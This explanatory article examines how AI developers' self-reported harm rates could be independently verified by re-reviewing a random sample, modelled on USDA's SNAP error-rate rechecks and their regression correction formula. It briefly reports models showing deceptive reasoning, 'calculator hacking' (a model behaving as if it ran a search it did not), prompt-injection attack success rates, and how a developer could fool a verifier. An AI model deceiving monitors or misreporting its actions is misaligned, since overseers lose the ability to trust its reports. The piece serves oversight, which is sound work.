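# Verifying AI developers' self-reported rates of harmful outputs by re-reviewing a sample

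## What does a self-reported harm rate claim, and what can a recheck show?

Sampled re-review is a way to check a rate that an organisation publishes about its own work. An independent party draws a random sample of the cases the organisation has already judged, judges them again, and uses any differences to correct the published rate. The US government has done this for decades with the error rates that states report for food assistance. AI developers now publish how often their systems produce abusive, dangerous or deceptive output, and outsiders usually cannot tell whether the figures are right.

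OpenAI published one such figure in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with a new family of models in July. OpenAI estimated that "approximately 8.6 out of every 100,000 production conversation turns" with the model GPT-5.6 Sol "would be graded as violating our harassment policy".

The 8.6 is a forecast, because OpenAI had not yet released Sol and had no Sol traffic to count. The company instead took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. A turn is one reply by the model. OpenAI's own software labelled the replies, and OpenAI warns that these labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. The conversations come from ChatGPT users who allow the company to use their data for model improvement, and exclude any that mix text with other media.

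A reported rate can depend heavily on how it was measured. Three months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gave an estimate for the older model of about 0.056% of turns, or 56 per 100,000, marked as potentially violating the harassment policy. That is about six times the July figure, but harassment probably did not fall that much, and most of the apparent drop presumably comes from changes in measurement. When OpenAI ran both models through the July procedure, only sexual content and mental health responses changed significantly. The company cautions that its pipeline had changed too much for a fair check of the April estimates.

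### From a log to a rate

A rate for a model already in use is simpler to follow. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured one for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The team works at OpenAI, so OpenAI is the *reporting body*, the organisation that publishes a rate about its own work. In food assistance, the reporting body is a state agency.

The team needed a written standard for each of 20 categories. Harassment, for example, covers abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, unless it belongs under hate. A *harmful output* is one that breaks a stated written standard like this. The phrase has no fixed meaning without such a standard, so any harm rate needs to be reported with the standard it uses.

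A harm rate also depends on the *case*, the unit that reviewers judge and count. Williams and colleagues used a single reply. Others might use a whole conversation, one user's activity over a week, or one run of an agent (a system that works through a task in many steps). In food assistance, the case is a household's monthly benefit. The choice can change the rate a lot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a sevenfold difference. Those figures count signs in conversations rather than harmful outputs, but the choice of unit affects harm rates in the same way.

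The next step is to draw a sample. The *target population* is all the cases that the reported rate is meant to describe, and the *sampling frame* is the list or log from which the sampled cases actually come. Williams and colleagues drew about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model, then read them and labelled only the last reply in each. This labelling is the *first review*, the reporting body's own judgement of the sampled cases. The rate is the number of flagged replies divided by the sample size. For harassment it was 63.4 per 100,000, which would be roughly 440 flagged replies in a sample of that size.

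Before release, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not violate the harassment policy (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). That is equivalent to 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs.

### Where the rate can go wrong

*Sampling error* comes from looking at some cases instead of all of them. It is usually measured by the *standard error*, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. For the harassment rate of 63.4 per 100,000, the standard error is only about 3 per 100,000 because the sample was so large. When the count is small, the error is larger relative to the count. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks. The standard error is about 6 flags, so another sample of the same size could easily have produced 28 or 40. Even a count of zero does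 not rule out a low true rate. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one event only if the true rate is around 3 per 100,000 or higher.

*Misjudged cases* are cases labeled wrongly in the first review. For example, GPT-5.5 scored badly on a test for hate, and OpenAI found that the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which its policy permits. A grader can also pass a reply that breaks the standard. Wrongly flagged cases lower precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and missed cases lower recall, the share of harmful cases that the grader flags.

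When harmful replies are rare, a classifier's false alarms tend to outnumber its correct flags. Suppose 100 replies in a million break the standard, and a classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless replies. It will flag about 1,090 replies, so the developer will report a rate of 109 per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. When the behaviour is more common, false alarms and missed cases may roughly cancel out. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the GPT-5 system card says a monitor found deceptive reasoning in 2.1% of the model's responses, with 81% precision and 84% recall. If those precision and recall figures held for those responses, the true rate would have been 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%.

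*Coverage error* arises when the sampling frame leaves out part of the target population or counts some of it twice. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, employees, the coding tool Codex, software that calls the models directly, and every conversation with a file attached. They state that their rates best represent the remaining conversations. By that description, 63.4 has no coverage error as a claim about those conversations, but it might be too low for ChatGPT as a whole, for instance if people who want help harassing someone prefer temporary chats. That seems plausible, though the data can't show whether they do.

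*Selective publication* means that the reporting body publishes only its flattering measurements, or publishes a number in a form that hides the size of the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that responses falling short of its standards on mental health had become 65% to 80% less common, but it gave no rate in real traffic for either the old version or the new. Readers cannot work out the rates from the reduction alone, because a fall from 30% to 10% and a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% are both two-thirds reductions. The omission does not show that OpenAI intended to mislead.

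Researchers can guard against selective publication by preregistering, which means filing their predictions and tests before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this, and then had to report that their main hypothesis had failed. Their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

### Judging the same cases again

The *verifier* is the independent party that rechecks the reporting body's judgements. It draws a random subsample of the cases in the first review and judges each one afresh against the same written standard, a step called the *re-review*. Because the subsample is random, how often the verifier disagrees with the first review there can be used to estimate how often it would disagree across all the cases.

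Suppose a developer judged 20,000 replies and found 200 harmful, a rate of 1%. A verifier rejudges 1,000 of them, clearing 2 that the developer had flagged and flagging 6 that the developer had passed. That is a net increase of 4 in 1,000, so the corrected rate is 1.4%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. A *regression estimator* is a formula that uses such differences to correct the reported rate, usually in a more refined way than this simple adjustment. In US food assistance, the rate being corrected is the *payment error rate*, which is overpayments plus underpayments above a set tolerance, as a share of all benefits paid.

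AI harm rates are often far below 1%, and at such rates a simple random subsample contains few or no harmful replies. At 63.4 per 100,000, a sample of 1,000 replies will contain fewer than one flagged reply on average. The usual remedy is to divide the population into parts, called *strata*, and sample each at its own rate. Conversations that a classifier has flagged might form one stratum, and all other conversations another.

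The verifier's independence matters because a grader can share the blind spots of the system it grades. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern about their own work, in which an OpenAI model judged models from four laboratories and may have been "marking its own homework". The ranking barely changed when they repeated the comparison with a different judge, which is mildly reassuring, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

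Re-review is designed to find misjudged outputs, both harmful ones marked harmless and harmless ones marked harmful. But even careful reviewers will sometimes disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so a gap between the first review and the re-review can also mean that the standard is vague.

A verifier who receives only the judged cases cannot detect coverage error, such as the omission of every temporary chat. To detect it, the verifier needs access to the sampling frame and something to compare it with, such as an independent count of the replies the company's servers sent in the same fortnight.

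Re-review does not reduce the sampling error in the first review, because it rejudges old cases rather than adding new ones, and the subsample adds sampling error of its own. Re-review also does not address selective publication. A verifier can confirm a published harassment rate exactly and still learn nothing about a category that the developer measured but did not publish.

Re-review would also miss another weakness in a forecast like the 8.6. Even if the verifier rejudged every reply that Sol wrote for the simulation and found all the labels correct, the forecast could still be poor. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would show 1.7 cases per 100,000 of what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They later measured 35.2 per 100,000 in real traffic, using the same grading procedure. They attribute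 the gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

### Re-runs, red teams and process audits

Three other checks are easy to confuse with re-review. The most familiar is rerunning a developer's test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of AI models, did this for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers. It compared published scores with its own for one model from each of eight developers. OpenAI had reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch got 84.5%. Meta had reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and Epoch got 67%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

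That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. One of the eight scores, for Mistral Large, came from a third party whose result the company had endorsed. Developers reported the other seven, and six of those are higher than Epoch's. The average gap across the seven is about one point, which could well be due to chance. But Epoch's standard errors run from 2 to 3.2 points, so for any single model the test could reliably detect only an exaggeration larger than about 4 to 6 points. Gross inflation is therefore unlikely, but modest inflation is possible. Epoch AI also notes that its method would not detect a systematic bias in its own runs.

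A re-run works because anyone with access to the model can ask it the same questions again. It scores the new answers and does not examine the developer's old judgements. Real traffic does not repeat, and Sheahan and Carroll observe that outside evaluators generally cannot see it. They instead had OpenAI's models answer prompts from a public collection of older chats, which predicted the rates in real use to within a factor of about three on average. That may be good enough to tell a rare failure from a common one, but it is much too coarse to check whether a published figure of 63.4 should be 80.

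Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to see whether it can be made to fail. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for this, tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 attacks that used hidden instructions to try to hijack the model during a task. OpenAI estimates that attackers who get 15 tries at each scenario succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the denominator is attacks, such rates show how hard a model is to break but not how often it produces harmful outputs in ordinary use.

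Test sets of deliberately difficult prompts have the same limitation. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 failed 17.8% of the time on hard harassment prompts. That is about 300 times the 0.056% already mentioned, which OpenAI estimated in the same document for prompts representative of normal traffic.

A process audit checks whether the reporting body followed its own procedure. Williams and colleagues say they filed their revised forecasts on 20 April 2026 and that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. An auditor could test that from file dates and access logs without reading any replies. The auditor would also accept a grader that counts every translated insult as hate, provided the team had written the grader down in advance and used it as written.

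## How does US food assistance check the error rates that states report?

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), still widely known as food stamps, gives low-income households a monthly sum to spend on food. More than 37 million people received it in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates* (2026). The federal government pays for the benefits, and state agencies decide who qualifies and for how much. Each state also estimates how much of this money it paid in error. As the verifier, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) rechecks part of each state's work and publishes an official payment error rate.

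Up to three people judge the same case. A caseworker sets the household's benefit, a state reviewer may later check that decision (the first review), and a federal reviewer may check the state reviewer's judgement. The caseworker's decision corresponds to an AI model's reply, and the state reviewer to the developer's grader.

### One household's case

Suppose that a mother with two children receives $500 for March 2026, in a state where 300,000 households get SNAP.

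Each month, the state draws about a twelfth of its sample for the year. *§ 275.11 Sampling*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets the required sizes. As of July 2026, a state with 60,000 or more households must review at least 2,400 cases a year, or at least 1,020 if it promises not to challenge the resulting rate on the basis of sample size. The smallest states must review at least 300. These numbers were the same in March 2021.

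Large states seem to prefer the smaller sample. No state selected more than 1,405 cases in fiscal 2023, according to USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025). California completed 907 reviews for nearly 3 million SNAP households, while Idaho completed 1,055 for about 62,000.

Under the 1,020-case plan, the mother's state needs 85 cases for March. It picks a random starting point in its list of households, which leaves out a few groups, and then takes roughly every 3,500th household. If the sample includes the mother, the state is not allowed to replace her with an easier case.

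A state reviewer works out how much food assistance the family should have received. The federal rules in eCFR's *Performance Reporting System* require a reviewer with no prior knowledge of the case. That excludes anyone who took part in the decision, discussed the case with staff who did, or knows the family. Local office staff can't do these reviews without USDA's approval.

The reviewer reads the file, interviews the mother in person and looks for outside evidence, such as payroll or bank records. If her account conflicts with that evidence, the reviewer must try to contact her again and settle which is right before recording an error. If she refuses to cooperate, the household loses its benefits. USDA has estimated that one review takes about nine hours.

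In this example, the mother reported a pay rise and the caseworker entered it wrongly. The state reviewer decides that the correct benefit was $450, so the state overpaid her by $50. This overpayment counts as zero in the state's error rate because it is below the tolerance, which is $58 for fiscal 2026. An error above the tolerance counts in full, so a $59 error would count as $59. The rules also excuse some larger errors, including many that result from applying a new regulation during its first 120 days.

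The state has until 24 July, 115 days after the end of March, to report its finding. USDA then selects a subsample of the cases the state has completed. The target is 400 cases a year for a large state and 150 for a very small one. USDA may take fewer if the state falls short of its own sample.

If USDA selects the mother's case, a federal reviewer works mainly from the state's file on the household and the state reviewer's records. The federal reviewer may also telephone the mother or her employer, or carry out a field investigation, but doesn't have to. Both reviewers can therefore miss a fact that never reached the file. USDA also examines how the state drew its sample and calculated its error rate.

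Rules added since March 2021 require states to open their SNAP records and computer systems to federal reviewers, including remotely. A state that wants to talk to an outside contractor about a sampled case must also give USDA 24 hours' notice and let it join the conversation.

Suppose the federal reviewer notices a payslip that the state reviewer overlooked. The correct benefit is now $420, so the overpayment is $80, all of which counts.

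The state can request arbitration only if its finding on a case differs from the federal one. It has 20 days to do so, minus one day for each day its original report was late. A USDA arbitrator who took no direct part in the re-review then has 20 days to decide. The arbitrator considers only the disputed points, but also corrects any arithmetic mistake in the benefit calculation.

A state has good reason to argue over a single household. The average monthly benefit in fiscal 2023 was $337, so a federal subsample of 400 cases covers about $135,000 in benefits. If the federal reviewer finds $80 of error where the state found none, the official rate rises by roughly 0.06 percentage points. If the reviewer instead finds the household ineligible, its whole $500 benefit counts as error, and the rate rises by about 0.37 points.

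USDA must finish the re-reviews and arbitrations for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) by 31 May 2027. It then uses a regression estimator to correct each state's rate and announces the results by 30 June. The mother's March benefit can therefore take up to 15 months to be included in an official figure.

### What the checking costs and changes

States reviewed 45,467 cases in fiscal 2023, when 22.2 million households received SNAP (Bauer and Schanzenbach 2026, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*). That is about one case for every 490 households. Each case covers a single month's benefit, so states reviewed only about one in 5,900 monthly benefits.

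Bauer and Schanzenbach, two economists who study food assistance, estimate that the reviews cost about $100 million a year, or about $2,200 per case. A footnote to their analysis gives a lower estimate of $92 million for 53,312 cases, or about $1,700 each. Both estimates are rough, and the one in the footnote is based on state costs, so it probably excludes the cost of the federal re-review.

Either way, checking a monthly benefit costs several times more than the average benefit itself. The sample can still be good value because its results apply to the whole programme, which paid out $90 billion that year. Checking cost an estimated 0.1% or so of that sum.

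The federal re-review covered 17,311 cases in fiscal 2023, or 38% of the state reviews in USDA's table, though USDA's website gives the share as about half. The national payment error rate was 11.02% based on the states' own findings, and the official rate was 11.68%.

Disagreements about cases explain only part of that 0.66-point gap. USDA also raises the error rate of any state that completes less than 98% of its required sample, and the average completion rate was only about 84%. A rough calculation from the states' completion rates and standard errors suggests that this adjustment accounts for about half of the gap.

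Results from states that avoided the surcharge are easier to interpret. Mississippi completed more than 99% of its sample, and the re-review still raised its rate from 9.04% to 10.15%. Kentucky completed just over 98%, and its rate stayed at 7.27%. The correction can also lower a rate. Minnesota reported 6.96% and received an official rate of 6.40%.

USDA doesn't have to rely on a state's sample if the sampling is deficient. Delaware reported an error rate of 13.88%, but it had not met the requirements for sampling and completing cases, so USDA assigned it a rate of 22.80%.

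### Why the payment error rate is not a fraud rate

USDA (2026) announced on 24 June that the national payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in improper payments. The rate for fiscal 2024 was 10.93%.

USDA called this a modest decrease, but the true rate might not have fallen. The standard error of the national rate was 0.25 percentage points in fiscal 2023, and USDA had not published the standard errors for 2024 and 2025 by August 2026. If they are similar, a difference of 0.31 points between two years could easily be due to chance.

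The $10.1 billion is the sum of overpayments and underpayments, so it also isn't the amount that taxpayers lost. Overpayments are about seven times as large as underpayments, which implies roughly $8.8 billion overpaid and $1.3 billion underpaid.

Many overpayments go to households that qualify but receive too much, as in the mother's case. A procedural mistake can even make an eligible family's entire benefit count as an error. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) misdescribed the same results when it said that more than $1 in every $10 "went to people who didn't qualify" and referred to states with "high fraud rates".

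The error rate does not measure fraud, because fraud requires intent and the review is not designed to establish it. A reviewer records whether the agency or the household caused an error, but a household can cause one by forgetting to report a change in income. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, its public explanation of the system, describes the errors as largely unintentional. Some are presumably fraud, but the sample leaves out households already under investigation for intentional violations, so the rate is not an upper limit on fraud either.

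The payment error rate also leaves out eligible people whom a state turns away, so a state could wrongly reject thousands of families without raising its rate. States draw a separate sample of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits, and USDA rechecks part of that sample too. In fiscal 2023, 44.52% of those decisions were wrong or broke federal procedure. That figure includes correct denials with procedural faults, so it isn't the share of households that were eligible.

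### One estimate, two ways to charge a state

USDA has long used the payment error rate to penalise states, and the older penalty allows for sampling error. A state is liable only if, for the second year in a row, there is a 95% statistical probability that its rate exceeds 105% of the national rate.

In fiscal 2023 the national rate was 11.68%, so the penalty threshold was about 12.26%. New York's official rate was 12.68%, and it had also been above the threshold the year before. It owed nothing because its standard error was 1.10 points, so its true rate could easily have been below 12.26%. New Jersey's rate was 35.70%, but it also owed nothing because its rate the year before was only 6.24%.

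A liable state's penalty is 10% of the amount by which its error rate exceeds 6%, multiplied by the benefits it issued. Pennsylvania had an error rate of 16.61% on $3.7 billion of benefits, so its liability was $39.5 million. The six states and the District of Columbia that failed the test had liabilities totaling about $102 million. USDA offered to let them spend half of what they owed on improving their administration and pay the other half only if they failed again.

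In July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that uses the same estimate differently. From October 2027 states must pay part of the benefits themselves, according to these bands:

| Official payment error rate | State's share of benefits |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The law uses the official rate itself (the *point estimate*), with no allowance for its standard error. For the first year, a state may choose its rate from fiscal 2025 or 2026. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies, so the mother's case will affect what her state pays in fiscal 2029.

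A state with an error rate at or above about 13.33% in fiscal 2025 or 2026 pays nothing until fiscal 2029 or 2030. KCUR's *States may soon owe millions of dollars for SNAP* (2026), citing the New York Times, attributes this delay to the need for votes in the Senate. At first, a state with a rate of 13.2% may therefore owe 15% of its benefits while a state at 13.4% owes nothing.

The sums are much larger than before. Pennsylvania's $39.5 million was about 1% of its benefits. Once the delay ends, the same error rate would cost it 15%, or about $558 million. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, estimates that states would owe a total of about $9 billion based on their fiscal 2025 error rates. Only nine states had error rates below 6% that year.

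### How often chance picks the band

Bauer and Schanzenbach object that the official rates are too imprecise for bands two points wide. The average state's standard error is about 1.1 points, so a 95% confidence interval spans roughly 4.4 points, more than the width of two bands. Even if a state's true rate were 9%, the middle of a band, a sample with that standard error would put the state in the wrong band about 36% of the time.

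To illustrate the problem, they used each state's official error rate and standard error for fiscal 2023 to estimate where a fresh sample might have placed the state. The table shows the results for five states, with the smaller chances filled in using the same calculation.

| State | Official rate (standard error) | Chance of paying 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 9.91% (1.00) | under 1% | 3% | 51% | 46% |
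| North Carolina | 9.72% (1.14) | under 1% | 7% | 53% | 40% |
| Arkansas | 9.57% (1.28) | under 1% | 11% | 52% | 37% |
| Colorado | 8.61% (1.19) | 1% | 29% | 57% | 12% |
| Kentucky | 7.27% (0.95) | 9% | 69% | 22% | under 1% |

Illinois issued about $4.5 billion in benefits that year. It would have had close to even odds of owing $453 million or $679 million, even though it ran the programme equally well in either case. California's rate of 13.40% was close to the threshold for the delay, so it had a 52.1% chance of paying nothing and a 47.5% chance of paying 15% of its benefits.

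These percentages show how much sampling error alone can change a state's bill. They are not forecasts, because they assume that each state's official rate is its true rate, which nobody knows, and that the sample is drawn again.

Bauer and Schanzenbach go further and argue that year-to-year changes in the rates are more likely to reflect luck than better or worse administration. They may be right about typical changes of a point or two, but luck can't explain New Jersey's jump from 6.24% to 35.70%, or Maryland's fall from 35.56% to 18.98%. Some states also have consistently low rates. By the economists' count, Idaho, South Dakota, Vermont, Wisconsin and Wyoming were below 6% in every year from 2022 to 2025.

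They also argue that this randomness weakens a state's incentive to reduce errors, because good work may go unrewarded. That may be true in a single year, but over many years a lower true rate still saves the state money. With a standard error of 1.1 points, a state that cut its true rate from 9% to 8% would lower its average share from about 10% of benefits to about 7.5%. Budgeting is the more serious difficulty, because nearly every state must balance its budget each year and can't wait for good and bad luck to even out.

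### The case for firm thresholds

Supporters of the law argue that states were careless because mistakes cost them too little. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins said the latest rates were further proof that "state accountability is severely lacking in SNAP". In 2025 the chairs of both agriculture committees in Congress cited the error rates as a reason to pass the law, according to RFD-TV's *USDA's yearly SNAP error rates slightly dip amid "Big, Beautiful Bill"*. The law was also meant to save money to help offset tax cuts.

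The older penalty compares each state with the national error rate, so its threshold rises when most states get worse together, which a fixed threshold would not do. The threshold was about 7.7% in fiscal 2019, when the national rate was 7.36%, and had risen to 12.26% by fiscal 2023. A state with a 10% error rate would have exceeded it only in the earlier year. In fiscal 2023, 28 states had rates above 10%, and few faced a penalty.

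Some evidence suggests that the threat of larger bills has changed what states do. A 2026 survey by the Urban Institute and the American Public Human Services Association, quoted by Reason, found that states were making "significant operational investments" in accuracy, including training and new technology. It's too early to tell whether these investments have reduced errors.

The law charges states based on the point estimate of their error rate and ignores the standard error. Congress could have kept the 6% threshold and charged a state only when the data showed with 95% probability that its true rate was higher. That would protect states from bad luck, but many states above the threshold would owe nothing. With a standard error of 1.1 points, a state whose true rate was 7.5% would avoid the charge in about six years out of ten. Using the point estimate spreads the mistakes more evenly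 between states that pay too much and states that pay too little.

Bauer and Schanzenbach don't think a confidence interval would solve the problem, and they want Congress to repeal the cost-sharing. Others have asked only for more time. A Senate farm bill drafted by John Boozman, a Republican from Arkansas, would delay the cost-sharing by one year.

By early December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to delay the payments required of states with high error rates. Boccia and Turman (2026) argued on 2 December, in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, that Congress should not use the farm bill to let these states keep passing the cost to federal taxpayers. The next day, the National Governors Association and eight other groups representing states, counties and cities asked congressional leaders to make a delay one of their priorities for the end of the session (*NGA Letter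 on SNAP Payment Error Rate Penalties*, 2026). Without a delay, the first states will start paying in October 2027.

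## How does a small recheck correct a reported rate, and how many cases does it need?

USDA computes the official error rates that decide each state's bill with a one-line formula. eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance* sets it out, first for overpayments:

y′ = y + b(X − x)

- X is the average overpayment per household that state reviewers found in their full sample.
- x is the average that state reviewers found in only those cases that USDA later rechecked.
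- y is the average that federal reviewers found in those same rechecked cases.
- b, the regression coefficient, is the typical rise in the federal finding for each extra dollar in the state's finding.
- y′ is the corrected average.

Suppose a state's reviewers find an average overpayment of $35 across their full sample. In the cases that USDA rechecks, the state's reviewers found an average of $33, and the federal reviewers find $37. If b is 0.9, the corrected average is 37 + 0.9 × (35 − 33), or $38.80. USDA then divides this by the average benefit in the state's sample. If that is $337, the overpayment rate is 11.5%, compared with 10.4% based on the state's own findings. USDA repeats the calculation for underpayments and adds the two rates.

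The bracket (X − x) adjusts for chance in which cases were rechecked. The state found slightly less error in the rechecked cases than in the full sample, so the federal average from those cases is probably a little low as well. The coefficient b converts the state shortfall into an estimate of the federal one.

The formula works the same way for harmful outputs. Each case counts as 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't, so the averages become rates.

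### Correcting a developer's rate

Suppose a developer judges 10,000 conversations and marks 50 as harmful, a rate of 0.50%. A verifier rechecks a random 1,000 of the conversations, including 6 that the developer marked as harmful. The verifier confirms all 6 and finds 4 more among the other 994.

So X is 0.5%, x is 0.6% and y is 1.0%. With yes-or-no judgements, b is the share of marked cases the verifier finds harmful minus the share of unmarked cases it finds harmful. Here that is 6/6 − 4/994, or about 0.996. The corrected rate is 1.0% + 0.996 × (0.5% − 0.6%), or about 0.90%.

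For any fixed b, y′ equals, on average, the rate the verifier would find by rechecking all 10,000 conversations. Across many random subsamples of 1,000, y would average that rate, and x would average X, so the bracket would average zero.

The correction doesn't depend on the quality of the first review. If the developer passed every conversation, X and x would both be zero, and the corrected rate would be the verifier's own rate in the subsample. If the developer judged by tossing a coin, b would be close to zero, and the developer's judgements would barely affect the corrected rate.

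In practice the verifier has to estimate b from the same subsample, which introduces a small bias. Engmark and Opsomer state in *Generalized regression estimation under misspecified sample design* that, for this family of estimators, the bias becomes negligible as the sample grows if the statistician has described the sampling correctly, however poor the regression model is.

The condition about sampling is essential. If a developer learned which 1,000 conversations the verifier would recheck and quietly corrected its judgements on only those, the verifier would find few differences, the formula would make almost no correction, and the errors in the other 9,000 would remain in the published rate.

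Missing cases can also bias the sample, because the households that reviewers fail to reach may differ from the rest. USDA adjusts for incomplete samples with a fixed formula rather than by estimating the missing errors. According to the eCFR, it adds 2(1 − C)S to a state's overpayment rate, where C is the share of cases completed and S is the standard error of that rate. It adjusts the underpayment rate the same way.

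If a state completes 84% of its cases and the standard error is 1 percentage point, the surcharge is 0.32 points. But if the missing 16% had an error rate 10 points higher than the completed cases, the true rate would be 1.6 points above the measured one. The surcharge gives states a reason to finish their reviews, but it doesn't measure the errors in the missing cases.

### What a good first review buys

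A better first review makes the corrected rate more precise. The approximate variance, which is the square of the standard error, is

Var(y′) ≈ S²(1 − ρ²)/n + S²ρ²/N

Here n is the number of rechecked cases and N is the number in the first review. S² is the variance of the verifier's judgements across cases, which is p(1 − p) for a rate p. (This S is different from the one in the SNAP surcharge.) The correlation between the two reviews is ρ, which is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when the first review gives no information about the second.

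The first term is uncertainty about the developer's mistakes, which only more rechecking can reduce. The second is sampling error in the first review.

In the example, ρ is about 0.75 and the standard error is about 0.21 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.3%. The table keeps the same sample sizes and a true rate of 0.9%, and varies only the quality of the first review. The last column gives the number of random cases a verifier would have to judge to get the same precision without the developer's judgements.

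| Correlation between reviews | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of verifier-only cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1,300 |
| 0.75 | 0.21 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 3,700 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 10,000 |

So a useless first review costs the verifier precision, but it doesn't push the estimate in either direction.

High agreement between the reviews does not guarantee a high correlation. In the example, the developer and verifier agree on 99.6% of conversations, but nearly all of those are harmless ones that almost any reviewer would pass. The correlation depends mostly on the few conversations that at least one of them considers harmful.

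The interval of 0.5% to 1.3% is also somewhat rough, because the whole correction comes from four missed conversations. An exact 95% interval for a count of four runs from about 1.1 to 10.2. If all the developer's marks are right, this gives a range of about 0.6% to 1.5% for the true rate. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because a small sample can more easily miss rare cases than turn up far too many of them.

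Narrowing the interval takes many more rechecks. The simple interval is about 0.41 points either side of the estimate. Cutting that to 0.3 points would take about 2,200 rechecks, and cutting it to 0.2 would take about 7,300. Even rechecking all 10,000 conversations would leave a margin of 0.19 points, which only a larger first review could reduce.

### The dispute over welfare data

Benefit errors are harder to estimate than yes-or-no judgements because they are measured in dollars. Most food stamp cases contain no error, as Puma and Hoaglin (1990) observed in *Food stamp payment error rates*, but a few contain large ones. The stakes were already high by 1990, because USDA had imposed $423.5 million in penalties on 49 states since 1981, and almost all of them had appealed.

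Part of the dispute was about whether a regression estimator suits such data. The textbook model for linear regression assumes that the points scatter evenly around a straight line, with errors that follow a bell curve, but welfare data meet none of these assumptions.

Hand (1990), in *A Resampling Analysis of Federal Family Assistance Program Quality Control Data*, used quality control data from Oregon's food stamp programme to examine how these departures affect the estimator's efficiency, meaning its precision for a given sample size. He used the bootstrap, which treats the sample as a stand-in for the population. A computer draws many new samples from it, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the estimate each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate varies by chance, without assuming a bell curve.

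Efficiency seems the right thing to examine. The estimator is valid because the sample is random, so it stays valid even when the data don't follow a straight line or a bell curve. Such departures can still make the estimator imprecise and the usual confidence interval misleading.

Suppose subsamples contain an average of one very large error each. About 37% of subsamples would contain none, and these would produce a low estimate and a narrow interval because their data would vary little. About 26% would contain two or more and produce a high estimate. The estimates would be correct on average across all subsamples, but a state would have only one subsample to work from.

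Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes, also used regression to correct state findings. A single case worth $2,873 raised Rhode Island's estimated error rate from 0.16% to 6.83% for half a year, and from 2.06% to 5.51% for the full year. These figures come from the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *FY 1981 Medicaid Quality Control Disallowances* (1992), a ruling on penalties against four states.

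After later revisions, the federal agency that ran Medicaid put Rhode Island's rate at 4.55%, 0.52 percentage points above its target. The 95% interval for that excess was 19.56 points wide, though part of that width came from uncertainty about the earlier year used to set the target rather than from the recheck.

The agency argued that careless state reviews had produced a low correlation between state and federal findings, which made the formula rely on the small federal subsample. The board disagreed. The four states had agreed with federal reviewers on 95.5% to 98.3% of all rechecked cases. The board found that the correlations were low because the subsamples contained so few errors that one or two disagreements could sharply lower them.

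The board also cited Morris Hansen, whom it described as the quality control programme's chief architect. He had written in 1988 that the size of the federal subsample was "the principal factor" in determining the precision of the estimates. Hansen had earlier assessed the checks on AFDC, the cash welfare programme of the time, for the federal office that ran it (Hansen and Tepping, 1987, *A statistical evaluation of AFDC quality control*). His statement carries extra weight because it implicated the federal side of a system he had helped to design.

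The board cancelled all four penalties, which totaled $2.76 million. It objected to imposing penalties based on such imprecise estimates, and it said the ruling did not affect the use of valid statistical sampling.

The states had suggested several remedies, including removing outliers. That would have helped Rhode Island, but if a caseload really contains some very large errors, always removing them makes the estimated rate too low. Sampling expensive cases more heavily, a variant of one remedy the states proposed, keeps the large errors in the estimate and makes it depend less on any one of them.

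Press and Tanur (1991) describe how the argument over estimation in food stamps, AFDC and Medicaid also became an argument about social policy and the sanctions themselves, so better statistics would not have fully settled it.

### The same formula in machine learning

Machine learning researchers often have many labels from a model but only a few reliable ones from people. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proposed combining the two to estimate an average, by taking the model's average over the large set and subtracting the model's average error on the small one.

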